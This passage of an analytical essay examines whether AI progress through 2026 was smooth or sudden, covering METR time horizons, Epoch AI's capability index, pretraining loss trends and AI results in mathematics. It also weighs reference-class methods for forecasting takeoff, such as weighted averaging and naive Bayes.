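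The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little gain in ability, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the old seven-month trend probably overstates how fast ability was growing before then.

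Progress sped up in stages. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times for AI time horizons of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for a burst of progress in 2025 that might have taken horizons to 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes.

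After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

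Extending the trend worked well. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. The old rate implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher to allow for a possible speed-up. Weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, though with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, but METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast.

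### Reasoning models as a possible jump

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem before they answer. Since the first ones came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

The change also came with a jump in scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.0. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September, and o1 scored 142.7 in December. These two gains put the field about a year and a half ahead of its trend of 6 points a year.

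Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this reading. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. For its index, time horizons and a combined mathematics score, two separate straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

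There are several reasons for doubt. On individual measures, some smoothly accelerating curves forecast almost as well as curves with a break, so the data cannot rule out a gradual speed-up. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no break, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. Developers also changed several things within the same few months, including how much computation a model spends on each answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the break in April 2024, before any reasoning model was public, with the pace rising from about 8 to 15 points a year.

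The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that still gets new posts, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with the research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. On this account, the same new method sped up each company once, and progress has not kept accelerating.

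Reasoning models look like a small discontinuity on the index. The jump in late 2024 was worth a year and a half of progress, compared with 351 years for the first non-stop Atlantic flight. The faster progress since then has mattered more, because the field now gains 14 points a year, enough to match the late 2024 jump every eleven months.

Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points in November 2026, an even smaller step. A line rising 14 points a year from o1's score reaches 169 by that date, so Fable 5.2's 174 was about four months ahead of the trend. According to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, the record has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023.

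### A change of slope in pretraining loss

Developers score pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would score 0.51.

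In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for 13 of the company's models, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability the models gave to the right word grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

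A change of slope differs from a jump because the measure pulls ahead of its old trend gradually, as it would if a research cycle suddenly got shorter. Each month at the new rate brings seven months of progress at the old rate, so the measure gains six months on the trend. If both rates held, OpenAI's loss would be ten years ahead of the old trend by about October 2027, though no single model would have stood out from the one before it.

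The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how flat the earlier line was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an ordinary explanation for the faster fall that followed. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That would be an overhang, though one that people in the industry largely knew about. Loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average from GPT-4's release to November 2026, so the recent rate is about three times the average.

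The measurements are also open to question. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, METR now estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

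Anthropic published its own curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI's post. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear, perhaps because the loss had never stalled.

The Epoch index and METR's own capability index show no break in early 2026. In 2024, by contrast, the Epoch index sped up while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat. According to Techkoll, Kaplan explains this by saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved what models could do but hardly affected loss. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them better can raise test scores even when loss barely changes.

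Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, index scores still rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall. Loss therefore accounts for only part of what models can do.

The index may have looked smooth partly because different methods produced the gains at different times. Reinforcement learning drove progress while pretraining stalled, and pretraining later picked up again. The long trend in transistor density also came from a series of techniques that followed one another.

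### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest evidence against smooth progress in these years. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after spending up to three days on some problems. In November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the FrontierMath benchmark. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad within its time limit.

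By November 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved almost all the problems in a harder tier that Epoch AI later added to FrontierMath, and mathematicians had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. gw mentions in passing that an OpenAI model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe flowing fluids. In early December Techkoll reported that another OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, that every smooth space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the ordinary one.

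The discontinuity formula cannot size this change. It divides the gain by the earlier yearly gain, and before these years AI had proved no famous open problems, so the divisor is zero. Graded tests give a calmer picture. Epoch AI's mathematics score combines several contests and FrontierMath in a model that treats each question as having a difficulty *b*. A system of ability *θ* then answers it correctly with probability

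1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. With *a* at 1, a system three units below the difficulty succeeds 5% of the time and one three units above succeeds 95% of the time. As with long tasks, a steady rise in ability can look like a jump.

Repeated attempts sharpen the threshold further. When a program can check a proof, a developer can let a system try thousands of times and keep an attempt that works. If each attempt has a 0.001% chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 1% chance of finding a proof. If each has a 0.1% chance, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance. The system would still fail 999 times in 1,000, but the public would see that a famous problem had been solved. Thresholds should be less sharp in work that no program can check.

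After their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky, and someone who had given their two views equal credence should now give his about two thirds. But both thought a gold unlikely, and the bet was more about how soon the ability would arrive than whether it would arrive in a jump. Pope came closest to predicting the mechanism in 2023, when he argued that training on checked answers could take models very far in mathematics.

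Nobody seems to have known what test score would correspond to the ability to prove a great theorem. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. People who followed the graded tests could tell that AI was improving very quickly at mathematics, but unlike Fermi, they had no theory for predicting from the scores when it would prove such a theorem.

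Mathematics therefore partly fits both comparisons. Developers targeted it and could check the results, and the graded scores rose without an enormous jump, much as the comparison with technology suggests. But the most important results arrived within months of each other. Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Such advances would matter more for takeoff than any theorem, because better pretraining improves the next model.

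### Slower effects on the economy

Businesses have moved much more slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in the autumn of 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025, and has kept rising. Economic growth was still about average in May 2026, far below the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires.

One would expect this even if AI's contribution were growing extremely fast from a small base. In Christiano's example, AI output triples every year, but total output is growing by only 2% a year three years before AI matches all human labour.

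Revenue is an earlier signal than output, but a noisy one. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue growth at the leading AI companies seemed to be speeding up because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow to the pace of the whole field now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

Benchmark results also differ from results in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the task length estimated from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would imply.

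Part of the gap may come from how companies collect such figures. Staff are likely to hand over harder work as the models improve, and if more than a fifth of the tasks they try are impossible, no model can succeed on 80% of them. METR also gives reasons to expect a gap, since its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas real jobs depend on context and on other people. Its agents also did worse on messier tasks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR's newer tests asked models to judge philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

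The slow spread of AI supports Kapoor and Narayanan's account of how inventions reach the economy. It does little to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth until very late, and the speed-up Christiano expects could still come before AI is far beyond human ability.

### How much a smooth record can prove

Smooth progress is evidence against the comparison with evolution only to the extent that the comparison predicted a leap by now. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a forecaster gave a 50% chance to a sudden leap within ten years, equally likely in each year. After three years without one, the chance that it is still coming in that period would fall to 41%. If the forecaster had spread the same 50% over four years, it would fall to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares give no dates, so the smooth record cannot confirm their view and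 does little to refute it. Steady growth can also precede a sudden change, as it did with hominid brains, where a forecast that nothing sudden would happen would have been correct for almost the whole period.

The evidence is stronger where people named a particular trigger for a leap. The growth of models up to GPT-4 already counted against Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that a larger model might be enough. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in computation for training leading language models at fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. There has still been no leap as large as the one to humans, though more computation does not always mean a larger model. Training models to reason gave them something earlier models lacked, and the field moved ahead by about a year and a half.

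These results make it less likely that size or longer reasoning alone will cause a leap. They don't show whether long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, which Yudkowsky and Soares also mention, would cause one, because no developer has yet added either in a form comparable to a person's.

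## Whether the comparisons can be combined

Three years of mostly smooth progress did not show which comparison is right, partly because the comparison with evolution never came with a date. A forecaster who sees some merit in both could combine them by averaging the forecasts based on each, treating both as evidence about a common question, or using different comparisons for different features of AI development. All three methods face an old problem about how to learn from past cases.

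### One event in many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Living in Madeira could harm nine out of ten English people and still help nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. If John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, the first figure is a reason for him to stay away and the second is a reason for him to go.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. For John Smith that would be English people with tuberculosis, if reliable statistics on them existed. For AI the narrowest class is empty, because no past case was, like AI, both an engineered technology and a process that produces general intelligence.

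In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every account of probability except those that put almost no limits on what a person may believe, not just accounts that define probability as how often something happens in a class. He concluded that a probability always depends on a condition. "The chance that AI jumps" is therefore incomplete until someone adds "given that it is a technology" or "given that it is a search for intelligent designs". Adding the condition removes the question of which number is the true one, but a forecaster still has to choose which number to act on.

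People usually choose a comparison based on a theory of how the thing works. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), a post by an experienced forecaster, gives the example of Tesla's share price. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year but was then $1,800, so its own record was a poor guide. Someone who thinks share prices move at random would ignore past prices and look up how much such prices usually move in six months. For AI, the post suggests that Robin Hanson would look at supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while Yudkowsky would look at a sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence.

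### What a record of past cases can do

The case for using such records is strong in ordinary planning. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls doing this himself while leading a team that wrote a school course on decision making in the 1970s. After a year, the members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

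Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and recommends the method only "if the reference class is properly chosen". He starts from the record of that class and then adjusts for what is special about the case.

Yudkowsky thinks the method works only when the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he cites Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days early but finished one day early, as they usually did. Many similar essays give a solid forecast of the next, but there is no comparable set of past AI takeoffs. His 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, describes a real outside view as looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing, and calls choosing analogies to support an argument "a whole different ballgame".

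In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people use the term "outside view" for many methods, some much better than others. Besides counting outcomes in a reference class of past cases, they use it for extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other uses benefit from the good reputation of that method. He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which involve fewer cases and looser similarities.

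By that standard, the history of technology comes closest to a reference class, though AI Impacts chose its 38 trends partly by looking for jumps. Human evolution and human culture are analogies, each based essentially on one species.

Hanson's set of past growth spurts falls in between. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Each later phase grew between 57 and 267 times as fast as the one before. Another speed-up in that range would make the economy double every 3 to 14 weeks, and Hanson's own extrapolation was one to two weeks. Three transitions are too few to establish whether there will be another or how large it would be.

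### Averaging the forecasts

The simplest way to combine comparisons is to average their forecasts, giving more weight to the one that seems more apt. Suppose a forecaster puts 30% weight on a class in which AI has a 60% chance of a jump in any three-year period, and 70% on a class in which the chance is 5%. The combined chance for the next period is

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%

The weights are the forecaster's probabilities that AI belongs to each class, so evidence should change them. A smooth period had a 40% chance in the jumpy class and a 95% chance in the steady one. After such a period, the weight on the jumpy class falls from 30% to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.665), or about 15%, and the forecast probability of a jump also falls.

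| Smooth periods so far | Weight on the jumpy class | Chance of a jump in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 21.5% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% |

The weights don't change if both classes predicted smooth progress so far and differ only about what comes later, so the forecast stays at 21.5% however long the smoothness lasts. Someone who takes the jumpy class from Yudkowsky and Soares is roughly in this position.

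The average also assumes that AI belongs entirely to one class and that the forecaster merely doesn't know which. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends using many classes at once, weighted by relevance. A reader's comment on it cites a 2011 machine-learning paper by Kristine Monteith and colleagues, who asked why the theoretically best way to average several models often does worse in tests than cruder methods. They found that it treats exactly one model as correct, so if the truth is a blend, more data push all the weight onto whichever model is least wrong. Averaging over mixtures of models worked better. Similarly, if AI hardware improves like an ordinary technology while some abilities appear abruptly without being trained for, years of data could make a forecaster more confident in a class that fits only some of the facts.

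Forecasters can combine the comparisons by averaging the probabilities and keeping the outcomes separate. Suppose one comparison implies a jump worth 20 years of progress and the other implies none. Weighting them equally gives a 50% chance of a 20-year jump and a 50% chance of no jump. Critics of averaging object that the result may describe a process that could not exist. They are right if the forecaster averages the outcomes, because that gives a ten-year jump, which neither comparison implies.

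It is harder to stop people from choosing weights that give the answer they want. Yudkowsky calls the dispute over which class AI belongs to "reference class tennis". Hanson groups AI with farming and industry. Another writer had grouped belief in a technological singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design. He suspects that people look for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

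Publishing the weights helps because readers can then work out what weight a given forecast requires. In the example, the forecast is 5% plus 55 percentage points times the weight on the jumpy class. Anyone who forecasts more than a 50% chance of a jump must therefore put more than about 82% of the weight on that class, and anyone who forecasts less than 10% must put less than about 9% on it. Readers can judge whether such weights are reasonable, though they also have to ask which classes the forecaster left out.

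### Two forecasts that used weights

The best-known weighted forecast of AI is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra asked how much computation it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train an AI that could transform the economy. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and considered several ways to count the computation that went into "training" the brain.

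| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A network with the brain's processing power, learning from tasks that take seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with longer tasks | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with the longest tasks | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
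| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor implies | 10% |

The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ calculations and the lifetime anchor is about 10²⁴. The forecast could average such different ideas because each gives an answer in calculations. It used evolution only as a very high estimate of the computation needed, so the 10% weight on evolution is not evidence about whether progress will be sudden.

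Cotra's report gave a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Developers have since trained models with more compute than the lifetime anchor, probably several hundred times more for Grok 4, without transforming the economy, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the weights hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed the date. But the extremes cancelled out because they lay on either side of that anchor, and forecasters can't count on that.

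The important mistake was in the growth rate. Cotra expected the effective computation available for training, which counts both hardware and better methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Her forecast required growth of about twelve factors of ten, which takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. An anchor ten times too high delays the forecast by only one or two years.

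In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor model in which AI also speeds up research. Its median was 2043, but when John Crox put measured growth rates into it in 2025, it gave 2030. Some of Cotra's conclusions depended much less on the details. Holden Karnofsky pointed out on his blog, Cold Takes, that if models kept growing at the rates she estimated, even her most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century.

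Davidson made his own weighted forecast earlier, in a 2021 report on semi-informative priors. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence. He wanted one based on little more than the fact that people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not yet succeeded.

In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance in the next year after *n* failed years is 1 in (300 + *n*). By the end of 2020 that was 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of success by 2036. Davidson chose the starting chance by looking at four classes of past events, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, developments that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He then weighted several ways of counting attempts, including by research effort and computing power,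 which raised the estimate to about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Six more years without success hardly change the simplest version of the method, which now puts the chance of success in the next year at 1 in 370. By design, the method ignores how capable AI systems have become, so its estimate doesn't reflect what has happened since. According to Astral Codex Ten, most forecasts by February 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Davidson's classes were a sensible place to start when other evidence was thin, but they deserved less weight as direct measurements of AI accumulated.

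### Comparisons as evidence

A forecaster can also use each comparison as evidence about an underlying question instead of giving it a share of the forecast. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which mapped debates about AI risk as a network of linked claims, did this in 2021. It asked how hard it is to improve an AI already near human level, and whether improvement becomes rapidly harder after that. If improvements are easy, a sudden rise in AI capability is more likely.

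MTAIR drew claims from human evolution, human culture, the human brain, machine learning and the longer history of AI. One claim is that hominid intelligence rose quickly without a matching increase in selection for it. Another is that people with the same basic brain design differ greatly in scientific ability. The project then used a naive Bayes classifier, a standard statistical tool that multiplies the odds by one factor for each claim:

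odds after = odds before × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

Each factor is the probability of the claim if improvements are easy, divided by its probability if they are hard. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that improvements are easy, or odds of 1 to 4. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true when improvements are easy and a 20% chance when they are hard, its factor is 3. Learning that the claim is true multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 4, or about 43%.

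The main advantage of this method is that it separates how certain a claim is from how relevant it is. Biologists can study how fast hominid brains grew without deciding what that implies about AI. If the forecaster above is only 70% sure of the claim, the forecast is a weighted average of 43% (if the claim is true) and 11% (if it is false), or about 33%. A claim that is equally likely either way has a factor of 1 and doesn't change the forecast, however striking the likeness.

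The classifier is called naive because it treats the claims as independent once one knows whether improvements are easy, which MTAIR's claims are not. If culture caused the human leap, the same event counts under both evolution and culture. The success of large models likewise counts under machine learning and again under the history of AI, as an example of general methods winning when computers get faster. A second claim with a factor of 3 would raise the 43% to 69%, but if it only redescribes the same event, the answer should still be 43%.

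Forecasters can correct this double counting by asking how much the second claim adds for someone who already accepts the first. If the second claim, given the first, is only 1.2 times as likely when improvements are easy as when they are not, the answer is 47%. Nobody can measure that 1.2, but writing it down lets others criticise the judgement. Averages can also count things twice. Listing the growth of hominid brains and the human leap as separate classes gives human evolution two shares of the weight.

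### Using a different class for each feature

Averaging and MTAIR's method both use past cases to answer a question about AI progress as a whole. A forecaster can instead divide AI development into parts and forecast each part from past cases that share its cause, because a similarity to a past case supports a prediction only if it helped produce the result in that case.

Computer chips show why the parts may need different treatment. The number of operations a chip could perform in sequence each second rose for decades, through several changes of design. That trend broke down around 2004 because smaller transistors leaked more current and produced more heat, although the past record had suggested that speeds would keep rising. According to a comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, the industry's planning reports had included accurately dated warnings of these problems, but their tables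 still showed speeds rising. Growth in the number of transistors on a chip had a different cause, and that number kept doubling, so a forecast for "chips" that averaged the two trends would have been wrong about both.

Cotra's forecast of growth also worked feature by feature, estimating spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of training methods from separate records. For efficiency she relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves up to about ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the easy improvements. Training a leading language model was a hard task, but the study she used measured progress on an easy one. A poorly chosen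 reference class for one feature therefore accounted for most of the error in the forecast.

Dividing the problem this way can still produce a combination that matches no real process if the parts don't fit together. Multiplying Cotra's estimates makes sense because cheaper chips and better methods each multiply the useful work that a given budget buys. Research is different because a shortage of chips may hold it back. A forecaster who takes rapid software growth from a model of self-improvement and steady gains in ability from the history of ships has to explain how both can happen at once. That requires a model of how the parts interact, such as the one Davidson built in 2023.

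The forecaster must also notice when a causal link behind a comparison no longer holds. *Model Combination and Adjustment* gives the example of a visitor to San Francisco who chooses a restaurant by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and past experience. The visitor then eats a berry that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. The reviews are as good as before, but they no longer predict whether the visitor will enjoy the meal. Similarly, the record of other technologies would no longer be a good guide to AI if AI took over its own development.

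This is the most defensible of the three methods where people understand the causes. In a comment on *Multitudinous outside views*, its author similarly says that weights are better than nothing but understanding the causes should work better. For abilities whose causes nobody understands, forecasters still have to treat the comparisons as evidence. Averaging makes most sense as a final step, when someone has to act on a single number and can't tell which of several explanations is right.

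### Whether a comparison can deserve no weight

Pope rejects any combination that includes evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he attributes the human leap to culture. He argues that if people understand what caused the leap, and AI development lacks that cause, then evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI, not even as an illustration.

He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other carmakers should not conclude that cars generally tend to explode, or even that they need more armour around the wheels.

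The argument is valid, but the investigators in his story have seen the landmines, and nobody is that sure about the human leap. In the averaging example, the forecaster put 30% weight on the jumpy class. If that class is evolution and the forecaster becomes 90% sure that Pope is right on both points, its weight should fall to 3%. The chance of a jump is then 6.7%, compared with 5% if evolution gets no weight, so Pope's conclusion is nearly right for someone who is nearly certain of his premises. If the forecaster is only 50% sure, the weight should fall to 15%, and the chance is about 13%.

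A forecaster should not keep some weight on the evolution comparison in case AI improves itself. Pope treats self-improvement as a separate mechanism. The forecaster should estimate it directly, from returns to research and the supply of chips, and including it under evolution as well would count it twice.

His other premise, that AI lacks the cause, depends on how developers train their models, and their methods have changed since he wrote in 2023. He thought developers would reproduce the human leap only if they created an inner learner, gave it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and left it unsupervised. One commenter asked whether reasoning models now come close to this, since they may work for a long time on a hard problem before training adjusts them.

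Another commenter pointed out that the model keeps its parameters from one problem to the next, while each animal's brain starts again, and that training can respond to the reasoning itself as well as to the final answer, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal learned. But the commenter expected developers to abandon reasoning in readable language, because other forms may work better, and this would make it harder for training to respond to what the model was thinking. An answer also involves far fewer steps than a brain's learning. Even if every token of a 100,000-token answer counted as a step of learning, the total would be about one twelve-thousandth of the 1.2 billion updates Pope estimates for a brain over 20 years.
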